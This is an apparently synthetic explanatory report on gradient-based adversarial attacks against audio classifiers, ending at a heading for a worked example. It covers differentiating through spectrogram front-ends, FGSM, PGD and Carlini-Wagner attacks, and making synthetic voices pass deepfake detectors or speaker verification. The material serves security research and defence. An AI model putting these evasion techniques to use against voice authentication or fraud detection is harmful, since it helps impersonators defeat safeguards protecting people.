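# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on audio classifiers and the limits of gradient masking

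## What is an adversarial example for an audio classifier, and what does gradient access give an attacker?

An audio classifier assigns a recording to one of a fixed set of categories, such as which command someone spoke, who is speaking, or whether a voice is human or synthetic. An adversarial example is a recording that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, but so slightly that a listener hears no change or at most a faint hiss. Most strong methods for finding such alterations use the classifier's gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the model's error would grow or shrink if each point of the recording changed slightly. Some defences only make this gradient useless to the attacker, without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it tends to fail against an attacker who knows about the defence.

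### From sound to label

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage. A converter measures the voltage at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to one of a fixed set of levels, and the resulting list of numbers is the waveform. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 measurements, or samples, per second (a sampling rate of 16 kHz) and store each as a signed 16-bit integer. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses this integer format in its attack on a speech-to-text system. Sixteen bits give 65,536 levels, or 32,768 steps from silence to full scale in either direction. Dividing by 32,768 puts the waveform between -1 and 1, and amplitudes below are on that scale unless noted otherwise. One second of speech at 16 kHz is a point in 16,000-dimensional space.

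Most systems process this list in two stages. A signal-processing front-end turns the waveform into features, and a trained model, today usually a neural network, turns the features into a score for each category. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual front-end, which cuts the signal into short overlapping frames, computes the frequency spectrum of each, groups the frequencies on the mel scale, which follows human hearing, and takes logarithms. The output is a log-mel spectrogram, a table of sound energy over time and frequency. Early deepfake detectors used the same two stages, but later designs such as RawNet2 learn from the raw waveform, as *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) recounts. The difference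 matters less to an attacker than one might expect, because the standard front-end is mostly differentiable too.

What an attack has to achieve depends on the classifier's task. Recognising speech commands means picking one word from a short list, and models make few mistakes on clean recordings. The model attacked in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) reached 98.37% accuracy on them. Similar models label street noises or acoustic scenes. Sound event detectors also mark when each event occurs, so an attack on one event has to leave the others unchanged. In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (2025), the rate of unintended changes was 5.18% on one detector and 0.67% on another.

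A speaker recognition system maps a voice to a vector, called an embedding, and measures how close it is to the embeddings of enrolled speakers. It may pick the closest speaker from a closed group, accept or reject a claimed identity (speaker verification), or do both. A deepfake detector classifies audio as either genuine or spoofed, and the attacker normally starts with a synthetic voice and wants it to be classified as genuine.

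### Goals, knowledge and budgets

Training a classifier requires a loss, a number that is large when the model's output fits the correct label badly. The loss is typically the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker continues the same computation back to the input, then changes the sound while keeping the weights fixed.

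*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition. For a recording x with correct label y, the adversarial example is the x + δ that maximises the loss subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2017) instead looks for the smallest δ that changes the label, and both versions are still in use.

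Robust accuracy is the share of recordings that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack with a fixed budget. The attack has to be named because results can differ widely between attacks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested a speaker identification model that correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered recordings. A single gradient step reduced this to 42.3%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each one, reduced it to 0% in ten steps with the same ε. The model was an older statistical one, not a deep network, so the weakness is not limited to deep learning.

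An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it output a label the attacker has chosen. With only two labels, the goals are the same. With more, a targeted attack can be much harder. For example, impersonating a particular bank customer is harder than being mistaken for somebody else. For speech-to-text, Carlini and Wagner consider untargeted attacks mostly uninteresting because one misspelled word does little for an attacker. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, however, evaluated defences only against untargeted attacks, which they considered harder to stop.

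A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit recordings and observe the outputs. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) uses "grey-box" for systems that return confidence scores and "black-box" for those that return only accept or reject, but this report uses "black-box" for both. A white-box attacker may still not know that the operator has placed a filter in front of the classifier. An adaptive attacker knows about the filter and designs the attack to work despite it. In the strictest version, the attacker also knows the filter's settings.

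The budget also needs a measure of size. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single sample. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so limiting it caps the total energy but lets the attacker concentrate that energy in a few samples. Kayhan and Yan allow 0.005 in L-infinity or 1.0 in L2. For a four-second clip at 16 kHz, these budgets are similar in size, because an L2 change of 1.0 spread evenly over the clip is about 0.004 per sample.

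### What a budget of 0.002 allows

Work on speaker recognition commonly uses an L-infinity budget of 0.002, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues adopted from earlier studies. In 16-bit audio, where full scale is 32,768 steps, this budget lets each sample move up or down by about 65 steps. In decibels it is 20 × log₁₀(0.002), or 54 dB below full scale. Over one second at 16 kHz, the L2 norm of the change can be at most 0.002 × √16,000, or about 0.253. Rounding to 16-bit integers shifts a sample by at most half a step, less than a hundredth of the budget, so it barely changes a perturbation of this size. Chen, Zhao and colleagues still saved every example in 16-bit form before testing it, because some perturbations that work in floating-point arithmetic fail after rounding.

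A change 54 dB below full scale is less than 54 dB below the speech, because speech is well under full scale most of the time. In the same experiments, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which measures how much stronger the original sound is than the added change, was 28.5 dB for the single-step attack and 31 to 33 dB for PGD. PESQ, an automatic estimate of perceived speech quality that runs from -0.5 to 4.5, was between 2.2 and 2.9. Those scores suggest that an attentive listener could notice the noise but would still understand the speech. The budget is also absolute, so the same 0.002 is more audible in a quiet recording than in a loud one. This makes budgets hard to compare between studies that set the volume differently.

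### Why the gradient matters

A model might compute its score as a weighted sum of 16,000 samples, with every weight equal to +0.01 or -0.01. The gradient of the score is the list of weights. An attacker who knows the gradient can move each sample by 0.002 in the direction of its weight's sign. Each move adds 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002 to the score, so the 16,000 moves together raise it by 0.32.

If the signs are random instead, about half of the contributions are negative and the sum mostly cancels. Its average is zero and its typical size (the standard deviation) is 0.00002 × √16,000, or about 0.0025. The aligned change moves the score about 126 times further, although both changes are the same size in either norm. A random-sign change would need an amplitude of about 0.25, a quarter of full scale, to have a typical effect of 0.32, and that would drown out most speech.

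This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An aligned change moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, while the expected effect of random noise is zero. Gong and Poellabauer noted that audio is an extreme case because half a minute at a high sampling rate contains over a million samples. Their own six-second clips had 96,000, and at that length the ratio between the effects of aligned and random changes rises from 126 to about 310. Whether the absolute effect also grows depends on the weights, which may be smaller in a model that adds up more inputs.

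Real networks are not linear, and the linear explanation of why they fail has not held up well. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed that networks behave almost linearly around a given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network's response bends along a line, and found more bends in the direction of a gradient attack than in a random direction. However, an attacker only needs the gradient to point in a far more damaging direction than a random one, which is easy to check on current models. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, on 1,000 recordings with either uniform random noise or a PGD perturbation added under the same L-infinity limit. The table gives the word error rate, which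 is the number of wrongly transcribed, missing or extra words as a percentage of the words actually spoken.

| Budget (ε) | Whisper, noise | Whisper, PGD | wav2vec 2.0, noise | wav2vec 2.0, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 5.25 | 5.25 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 0.0001 | 5.28 | 6.75 | 3.89 | 5.77 |
| 0.001 | 5.21 | 38.46 | 3.89 | 10.06 |
| 0.005 | 5.51 | 76.78 | 4.02 | 17.38 |
| 0.02 | 6.14 | 95.52 | 5.23 | 34.12 |

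At a budget of 0.001, noise has no measurable effect on Whisper's errors, while PGD multiplies them by seven. PESQ scores for noise and attack were close at each budget, so a difference in loudness cannot explain the gap. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. wav2vec 2.0 makes fewer errors at a budget of 0.02 than Whisper does at 0.001.

### The first audio attacks, and who has the gradient

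Adversarial examples were first found for image classifiers. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, extended them to networks that recognise musical genre from spectra. Because neighbouring frames of a spectrogram overlap, an arbitrarily altered spectrogram may not correspond to any possible sound, a problem that images do not have. The attack therefore projected the result of every gradient step back onto spectra that a real waveform can produce. On a collection of Latin music, it cut one network's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.03 at an average SNR of 37.8 dB. A convolutional network's accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.21, and only with much louder changes, at 9.6 dB. Kereliuk and colleagues could hear the distortion but considered it very minor, with pitch, rhythm and lyrics intact.

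In 2017 Cisse and colleagues attacked a speech recogniser. About 100 listeners could tell the altered clips from the originals only 53.73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The altered clips also badly degraded Google Voice's transcripts, even though the researchers did not have that system's gradients. Later that year Gong and Poellabauer changed the waveform directly, so they did not need to rebuild sound from features. With a budget equivalent to 0.03 on the scale used here, one network's error in telling sad from angry speech rose from 16% to 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a small listening test with a slightly larger budget, ten people still identified every emotion correctly and judged every clip natural. Unattacked speech that the researchers had converted to features and back passed as natural only 6% of the time. In January 2018 Carlini and Wagner made a speech-to-text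 system output any phrase they chose, with a 100% success rate and a perturbation whose peak was on average 31 dB below that of the original.

All of these attacks used the gradients of a model that the researchers had access to. Outside research, *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* attributes such access to insiders and to people attacking publicly documented models. The public models are the larger risk. Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and the speaker model that Chen, Zhao and colleagues attacked all have published weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can compute exact gradients on their own computer without querying the service under attack. Kayhan and Yan did this with three published deepfake detectors. With no defence in place, between 73% and 100% of the synthetic voices they altered passed as genuine, depending on the detector and the attack.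 Keeping the weights secret reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because examples made on a public model sometimes work on a private one.

Kayhan and Yan justify the white-box assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. They add that a defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands weaker ones. That inference holds only if the white-box attack makes good use of its access. If a defence has only degraded the gradient, a white-box attack that follows it can do worse than a black-box attack that doesn't use gradients.

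## How does a gradient pass through the spectrogram back to the waveform?

Backpropagation through a classifier's network gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the features, but an attacker who changes the sound needs the derivative with respect to each waveform sample. Getting it requires differentiating through the front-end, which computes the features from the waveform. Some early attacks on speech recognisers avoided this by choosing features first and then inverting the feature extraction, but the resulting audio mostly sounded like noise. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues rewrote the front-end of Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, as extra layers at the bottom of its network, so that backpropagation could continue down to the samples. When they set no limit on how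 audible the changes could be, 500 gradient steps made Kaldi output their target sentences with a word error rate of 1.43% relative to those targets. Carlini and Wagner differentiated through a mel-based front-end in the same year.

### The front-end, step by step

The first step cuts the waveform x into overlapping frames of N samples, each starting H samples after the one before, and multiplies every frame by a window w that fades out its edges. The discrete Fourier transform then measures the strength of evenly spaced frequencies, called bins, in each frame. Splitting each bin's complex value into a real part a[k] and an imaginary part b[k], as Schönherr and colleagues do, simplifies the derivatives. The power in bin k is a[k]² + b[k]².

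Each mel filter adds up the power in a range of neighbouring bins, using fixed weights F. The next step takes the logarithm of each sum, usually with a small floor η (eta) inside it so that silence does not give minus infinity. The result is the log-mel spectrogram, which some classifiers take as input. Computing mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) requires one more step, a cosine transform across the B mel bands, and most systems keep only the first dozen or so coefficients.

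| Step | Formula | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Framing and window | u[n] = w[n] · x[tH + n] | w[n] |
| Fourier transform | a[k] = Σ u[n] cos(2πkn/N) and b[k] = −Σ u[n] sin(2πkn/N) | cos(2πkn/N) and −sin(2πkn/N) |
| Power | P[k] = a[k]² + b[k]² | 2a[k] and 2b[k] |
| Mel filterbank | M[j] = Σ F[j,k] · P[k] | F[j,k] |
| Logarithm | L[j] = ln(M[j] + η) | 1 / (M[j] + η) |
| Cosine transform | C[q] = Σ D[q,j] · L[j], with D[q,j] = cos(πq(j + ½)/B) | D[q,j] |

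The window, the Fourier transform, the mel filterbank and the cosine transform are fixed weighted sums, so their derivatives are the same for every recording. Only the derivatives of the power and the logarithm depend on the recording. Some front-ends replace the power with its square root, the magnitude. The derivatives of the magnitude are a[k] and b[k] divided by the magnitude.

The chain rule multiplies these derivatives together from the bottom of the table to the top. Let G[q] be the derivative of the loss with respect to coefficient C[q], which backpropagation through the network supplies. For frame t the calculation is then:

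- s[j] = Σ D[q,j] · G[q], summed over the coefficients q
- r[k] = Σ F[j,k] · s[j] / (M[j] + η), summed over the mel bands j
- g_t[n] = w[n] · Σ 2r[k] · (a[k] cos(2πkn/N) − b[k] sin(2πkn/N)), summed over the bins k

The three lines give the derivatives of the loss with respect to the log-mel energies, the bin powers and the frame's samples. If the classifier takes log-mel features as input, s comes from the network and the first line is not needed.

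Frames overlap, so each sample appears in several of them, and its total derivative is the sum of its derivatives in those frames. For sample m, this is Σ g_t[m − tH] over t, where g_t is the gradient with respect to frame t and H is the number of samples between frame starts. Prinz and Flexer (2020), in *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, used frames of 2,048 samples that start 512 samples apart, so each sample's total derivative is a sum of four terms. These terms partly cancel if they have opposite signs.

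Prinz and Flexer built their front-end with torchaudio, the audio library of the machine-learning framework PyTorch. PyTorch records every operation and applies the chain rule automatically, so nobody has to program the gradient calculation by hand. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, likewise treat the whole path from waveform to mel spectrogram as a single differentiable function. The gradient can also continue past the waveform. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* carries it back through the decoder of a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound, and stops just before the codec's quantisation step, which has no useful derivative.

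A power spectrum contains no phase, the position of each wave within its cycle, but the gradient still depends on phase because a[k] and b[k] are computed from the current waveform. An attacker who follows the gradient adds a wave that lines up with the one already in the bin, so they don't need to reconstruct phase from the features.

### A worked example

For example, the four-sample frame (1.0025, −0.0025, −0.9975, −0.0025) is the sum of a loud wave, (1, 0, −1, 0), and a very quiet one, 0.0025 × (1, −1, 1, −1). At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, these are tones at 4 kHz and 8 kHz. The example uses no window or mel filters, and the logarithm has a floor of 0.000001. The first sample is slightly above full scale to keep the arithmetic simple.

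The Fourier transform gives 0 in bin 0, 2 in bin 1 and 0.01 in bin 2, all with zero imaginary part. A fourth bin mirrors bin 1, and front-ends discard it. In bin 1 the power is 4, and its derivative with respect to the samples is 2 × 2 × (1, 0, −1, 0). Dividing this derivative by 4.000001 gives a log-power gradient of almost exactly (1, 0, −1, 0). In bin 2 the power is 0.0001, and its derivative is 2 × 0.01 × (1, −1, 1, −1). The divisor is 0.000101, so each entry of the log-power gradient has a magnitude of about 198.

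| Bin | Power | Gradient of the log power | Change in log power if samples move by at most 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant offset) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | up to +4.17 |
| 1 (loud) | 4 | (1, 0, −1, 0) | between −0.004 and +0.004 |
| 2 (nearly silent) | 0.0001 | (198, −198, 198, −198) | between −3.01 and +1.17 |

The last column gives the exact effect of the largest allowed change. The same budget that moves the loud bin's log power by 0.004 (an imperceptible 0.02 dB) can raise the quiet bin's by 1.17 (5 dB) or lower it by 3.01 (13 dB). A logarithm responds to relative changes, and 0.002 per sample is a large relative change only where there is little sound. For a bin of amplitude A, each entry of the gradient is at most 2A / (A² + η), which is close to 2/A when the bin is well above the floor. This bound peaks at 1,000 when A is 0.001 and shrinks for smaller A.

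The table also shows two cases where the gradient predicts changes poorly even though every step is differentiable. For bin 2, a straight-line prediction gives a change of 4 × 198 × 0.002, or about 1.58, in either direction, which overestimates the increase and underestimates the decrease. This curvature is one reason to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Bin 0 allows the largest increase, but its gradient is zero because its power is at the minimum. Starting the attack from a small random perturbation, as Prinz and Flexer did in one of their attacks, moves such bins off the minimum.

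### Where attacks put their energy

If the classifier weighted the log powers of bins 1 and 2 equally and the attacker wanted to raise both, the gradient would be the sum of the two bins' gradients, about (199, −198, 197, −198). Moving each sample by 0.002 in the direction of the gradient's sign puts the whole perturbation into bin 2, the quiet bin. Speech has little energy at high frequencies, so perturbations from attacks on log-spectral features would probably appear there.

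Mel filters weaken this effect. If one filter added up bins 1 and 2 with equal weight, the divisor for both would be 4.0001, and the quiet bin's gradient would fall from 198 to 0.005. A quiet bin therefore gives the attacker no special advantage unless the whole band is quiet, as it is in pauses and in the upper bands during vowels. Even then, the network's weights may be such that the classifier's output barely depends on that band, in which case its sensitivity doesn't help the attacker.

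Measurements of real attacks partly agree with the two-bin calculation. The perturbations spread over more of the spectrum than it suggests, but most of their effect relative to the original sound is in quiet regions. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) compared a recording with its adversarial version and found a perturbation spread evenly over time and frequency, much like white noise, that stood out clearly only at high frequencies. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022) likewise explains that, for a speech recogniser, perturbations are relatively more prominent where speech is weak. Prinz and Flexer describe their quietest attacks as barely audible or as faint high-frequency noise.

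The pattern can arise without a logarithm. Kereliuk and colleagues attacked networks that took plain magnitudes as input. One attack made a network label a Mozart excerpt as reggae, and the main visible differences were again at high frequencies. Their systems divided the magnitude at each frequency by its standard deviation over the training set. Music varies less in absolute terms at high frequencies, so this division probably amplifies small changes there much as a logarithm does.

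*Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* (2020) reached a different result. It restricted perturbations to different frequency ranges of an audio event classifier's spectrogram and found that perturbing the lower frequencies was more effective. It perturbed the spectrogram directly, so the front-end's derivative did not affect the result. The finding concerns which features the network relies on, whereas the derivative determines how much an attacker must change the waveform to alter each feature.

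The gradient's path can affect a perturbation's frequencies more than the attack's goal does. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) perturbed the internal representation of a neural codec and used the codec's decoder to produce the sound. The perturbations peaked between about 1.8 and 2.5 kHz and had almost no energy above 4 kHz. Random changes to the same representation also favoured low frequencies, and the adversarial objective only narrowed the range further.

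An attacker may also avoid quiet regions, where noise is easier to hear than it is under a loud sound. *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (2026) removes the perturbation from low-energy regions and keeps it only in high-energy ones. The drawback, as the calculation above shows, is that a loud bin needs a much larger change than a quiet one for the same effect on its logarithm.

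### Where the chain breaks

A fault in the gradient's path back to the waveform can make an attack fail for reasons unrelated to the model, so the classifier looks more robust than it is. The attacker can remove some faults by rewriting the step that causes them, but others come from the operation itself.

Resampling is the simplest case to repair. Suppose a system converts 44.1 kHz audio to 16 kHz with an ordinary signal-processing library before passing it to PyTorch. PyTorch doesn't record the conversion, so the gradient stops at the 16 kHz samples. But resampling at a fixed ratio only takes weighted sums of nearby samples, so writing it as a convolution in PyTorch restores the exact gradient. Chen, Zhao and colleagues call a transformation differentiable if a framework with automatic differentiation can implement it, a definition they acknowledge is not rigorous. Down-sampling, smoothing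 and frequency filters all meet this definition. The rewritten version must match the original closely, including the filter that removes high frequencies before down-sampling, or the attacker gets an exact gradient for a slightly different system.

Normalisation can produce a wrong gradient when software treats statistics computed from the recording as constants. Prinz and Flexer subtracted a mean and divided by a standard deviation, both computed once from the training data, so the derivative was a fixed scale factor. Other systems subtract each band's average over the recording itself, which makes every frame depend on all the others. If an attacker raises one band by the same amount in every frame, the average rises equally and the features do not change. Software that treats the average as a constant would still compute a gradient that favours this change. Computing the average inside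 the framework corrects the error.

Front-ends that use the magnitude can break the gradient when a bin is exactly zero. The derivative of a square root grows without limit as its argument approaches zero, so in a silent bin the chain rule multiplies infinity by zero, and many programs return "not a number" (NaN). The next step back sums over all the bins, so a single NaN makes the gradient NaN for every sample in the frame, including samples shared with overlapping frames. Zero-padding at the end of a short clip is enough to trigger this. Adding a small constant under the square root, or using the power instead, fixes the problem with almost no effect on the features.

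Clamping is harder to work around than an additive floor because it makes the derivative exactly zero below a threshold. Some front-ends replace any value below a floor with the floor itself, and some clamp everything more than a fixed number of decibels below the loudest point. A faithful reimplementation has the same flat region, although an allowed change in the waveform may be large enough to lift a bin out of it. An attacker can start from a random perturbation that already exceeds the threshold, or compute the gradient with an additive floor and test each candidate on the real front-end.

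Speaker recognition systems often use voice-activity detection to discard silent frames, which requires a yes-or-no decision about each frame. The gradient passes normally through the frames that are kept, but the decision itself has a derivative of zero except at the threshold, where it jumps. An attacker who adds a little noise to a pause may therefore turn a discarded frame into a kept one, a change the gradient doesn't capture. Rewriting the detector in PyTorch doesn't help, because the jump remains. One workaround is to recompute the decisions after each step and treat them as fixed in between. Another is to replace the hard threshold with a smooth one for the gradient only, which is a form of the stand-in technique called BPDA.

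A numerical test catches most programming errors of this kind. In the worked example, moving the samples by 0.00001 in the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) should raise the log power of bin 2 by 198 × 4 × 0.00001, or 0.00792. Running the front-end on the altered frame gives an increase of 0.00791. A large disagreement would suggest a broken step. The test misses clamps or thresholds that only a larger change would cross.

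### Rounding to 16 bits

Rounding to 16-bit integers is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Attackers usually leave rounding out of the gradient computation and round the finished example.

A perturbation that uses the common budget of 0.002 is far larger than the rounding error, but rounding can erase a much quieter one. If the original was a 16-bit recording and the attack moves every sample by less than half a step, rounding restores the original exactly.

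The quietest published attacks approach that limit. Prinz and Flexer's highest average SNR was 64.26 dB, although with those settings the attack produced a wrong label for only three recordings. For a recording with a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation at that SNR has an RMS of about two integer steps, so rounding could plausibly matter. At 40 dB, which is more typical of their results, the perturbation's RMS would be about 33 steps.

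Rounding can also undo examples that barely cross the decision boundary, whatever the size of the perturbation. Prinz and Flexer stopped each attack as soon as the label changed, which keeps the perturbation small but leaves little margin. A small margin may be why Chen, Zhao and colleagues saw some examples fail after rounding even at budgets of many integer steps. An attacker can avoid the problem by rounding the candidate after every iteration, checking the label of the rounded version, and continuing until it has some margin.

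Saving the audio also clips samples beyond full scale. In the example frame, this would reduce the first value from 1.0025 to about 1. The loud bin would hardly change, but the amplitude in bin 2 would drop from 0.01 to about 0.0075, and bin 0 would no longer be empty. Like rounding, clipping mainly affects the quiet bins that the attack depends on most.

Louder perturbations survive rounding far coarser than that used in any audio file. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), which uses adversarial audio to stop bots from transcribing spoken CAPTCHAs, rounded the integer sample values in its recordings to multiples of a fixed step, testing steps from 128 to 1,024, and the recogniser's error rate did not fall substantially.

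### Changing the spectrogram and inverting it

An attacker can avoid differentiating the front-end by perturbing the spectrogram with an image attack and converting the result back into sound. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, argue that this takes less computation than attacking the waveform, because a waveform has so many dimensions. However, Prinz and Flexer's two targeted waveform attacks succeeded after a median of only 23 to 72 steps, depending on the settings.

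Converting an attacked spectrogram back to audio is difficult because an image attack can produce a spectrogram that no waveform has. For example, it can make one frame completely silent and fill the next with a steady tone, which is impossible in real audio when the overlapping frames share half or more of their samples. In Prinz and Flexer's front-end, every 512 new samples produce 1,025 spectral values before the mel step, so an attacker cannot choose those values freely. The mel step then discards detail. Koerich and colleagues reduced 257 frequency values per frame to 64, and many different power spectra give the same 64 numbers.

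The Griffin-Lim algorithm is the standard method for finding a waveform whose spectrogram is close to a given one. It combines the desired magnitudes with a guess at the phases, converts the result to a waveform, and computes that waveform's spectrogram. It then keeps the new phases, restores the desired magnitudes, and repeats. Each round moves the waveform's magnitudes closer to the desired ones, but they may never match, and the mismatch can remove part of the perturbation.

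Kereliuk and colleagues limited this loss by including the conversion in each step of the attack. After each gradient step, they set negative magnitudes to zero, attached the original recording's phases, and converted the result to a waveform and back once. The next gradient step could make up for whatever the conversion had undone. One conversion per step was enough because the original phases were nearly right.

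Koerich and colleagues converted spectrograms back to sound only once, after the attack was complete. They attacked a network that classifies music into ten genres from spectrograms. An iterative attack reduced the network's accuracy from 75.84% to 11.58% on ordinary spectrograms and from 81.87% to 12.09% on mel spectrograms, measured before any conversion to sound. Unaltered audio could be reconstructed almost perfectly from ordinary spectrograms with their original phases, with an SNR above 90 dB. Reconstruction from mel spectrograms with Griffin-Lim gave an average SNR of only 8.71 dB, which means the amplitude of the waveform error was more than a third of the music's, even without an attack. Inaudible phase errors also lower the SNR, but Koerich and colleagues judged these reconstructions too noisy to use and left them out of the next test.

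That test fed the audio from the attacked ordinary spectrograms to a second network, trained on raw waveforms. This network's accuracy fell from 78% to 28% with a single-step attack and to 33% with the iterative one, even though the iterative attack was better at fooling the spectrogram network. The iterative attack also added quieter noise, with an SNR of 20.2 dB against 14.6 dB for the single-step attack. Koerich and colleagues did not test random noise of equal strength, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the adversarial pattern rather than noise alone. All four of their listeners noticed a difference in the recordings, which most described as a small background noise.

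Prinz and Flexer attacked the waveform directly and compared the effect with that of white noise. Their classifier distinguished 12 instruments and singing voices with 83.5% accuracy on 200 recordings. Their most successful attack reduced accuracy to 2.4% at an average SNR of 39.5 dB, while white noise at 42 dB left it at 79%. Isolated notes make this a demanding test because they contain little other sound to hide a perturbation. A single-step attack needed a perturbation louder than the instrument to reduce accuracy to 25%.

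Prinz and Flexer compared these results with earlier attacks on genre classifiers by Kereliuk and colleagues, whose average SNRs ranged from 11 to 34.5 dB depending on the network and how confident it had to be in the wrong answer. The tasks and networks differ too much to tell from the gap which method is better, and Kereliuk and colleagues came close to the same SNR on a simpler network. The waveform attack has a clearer advantage in that it always produces a real sound, with a perturbation of known size.

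Researchers still often perturb the features rather than the waveform. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) add perturbations to normalised log-mel spectrograms. With a budget of 0.01 in those units, a normally trained network scored 0.02 on a robustness scale where 1 means no loss of performance. This shows that the network is sensitive to changes in its features, but the budget doesn't correspond to a fixed size of change in the waveform. In the worked example, the same waveform budget changed the log power of one bin by 0.004 and that of another by more than 1. A feature budget that is the same for all bands therefore allows changes in loud bands that would need an audible perturbation, and rules out changes in quiet bands that a tiny perturbation could produce. Robust accuracy against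 such an attack doesn't establish robust accuracy against changes to the waveform.

### Raw-waveform networks and learnable front-ends

A network that reads the waveform directly needs no separate front-end derivative, because ordinary backpropagation reaches the samples. This avoids the faults of external feature extraction, although resampling, rounding and voice-activity detection may still come first. The first layers of many such networks resemble a front-end. The raw-waveform network that Koerich and colleagues tested begins with 32 fixed filters modelled on the ear. It has no logarithm, so its first layers have no built-in step that divides the gradient by each band's energy, though later layers may learn a similar compression.

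*Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022) compares two learnable front-ends, SincNet and LEAF, with log-mel features. SincNet learns the lower and upper limits of a set of band-pass filters. LEAF learns the filters together with the averaging over time, the compression and the normalisation. Both front-ends must be differentiable to be trained, so anyone with the weights can compute the gradient through them without rewriting anything.

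LEAF can replace the logarithm with per-channel energy normalisation, which divides the energy in each band by a running average of that band's recent energy, so a small absolute change in a quiet band still has a large effect. *LEAF* (2021) found that both versions of the front-end were more accurate than mel filterbanks on speech commands with Gaussian noise added during training and testing. That is weak evidence about attacks, since Whisper also tolerated random noise but not PGD. The benefit for ordinary accuracy is also uncertain. In *EfficientLEAF*, Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022) matched LEAF on six tasks with 3% of the computation, but neither front-end consistently beat a fixed mel filterbank.

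Prescott and colleagues compared Whisper, which reads log-mel spectrograms, with wav2vec 2.0, which reads the raw waveform. Wav2vec 2.0 made far fewer errors under the same attack budgets. The front-end may have contributed, but the models also differ in architecture, training data and output method, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. A fair test would train the same network on the same data with each front-end and attack the waveform in both cases.

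## How do attackers turn the gradient into a small change that fools the model?

The gradient at the original recording gives the most damaging direction for a very small change. Most attackers allow larger changes, and the gradient may be different by the time the change reaches the allowed size. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step using only the gradient at the original recording. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each of many small steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack also takes many steps, but it sets no fixed limit on the size of the change and looks for the smallest one that works.

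### The update rules

FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced for images, moves every sample by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ loss(x, y))

Here y is the correct label and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the samples. A targeted attacker uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step. The sign function keeps the direction of the slope for each sample and discards its steepness. If the loss were linear, no other change within the same L-infinity budget could raise it further.

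PGD applies the same rule repeatedly with a smaller step size α:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ loss(x + δ, y)))

The clip function limits the change in each sample to between -ε and ε. The perturbation δ starts at zero or at a random point within this budget. It never reaches the edge of the budget if the steps are too small or too few, and it overshoots if they are very large. Chen, Zhao and colleagues set the step size α to ε/5, so five steps can take a sample from its original value to the edge and ten can take it from one edge to the other.

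The Carlini-Wagner attack, also first developed for images, minimises a sum of two terms:

‖δ‖² + c · max(Z_correct − Z_wrong, −κ)

Z_correct is the model's raw score for the correct label, before the model converts scores into probabilities, and Z_wrong is the highest score among the other labels. The second term falls as Z_wrong rises relative to Z_correct. It stops falling once Z_wrong exceeds Z_correct by κ, the confidence margin, and from then on the optimiser only makes the perturbation smaller. If the weight c is too low, the attack fails, and if it is too high, the perturbation is louder than necessary, so the attacker searches for a good value by repeatedly narrowing an interval.

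### A worked example with two samples

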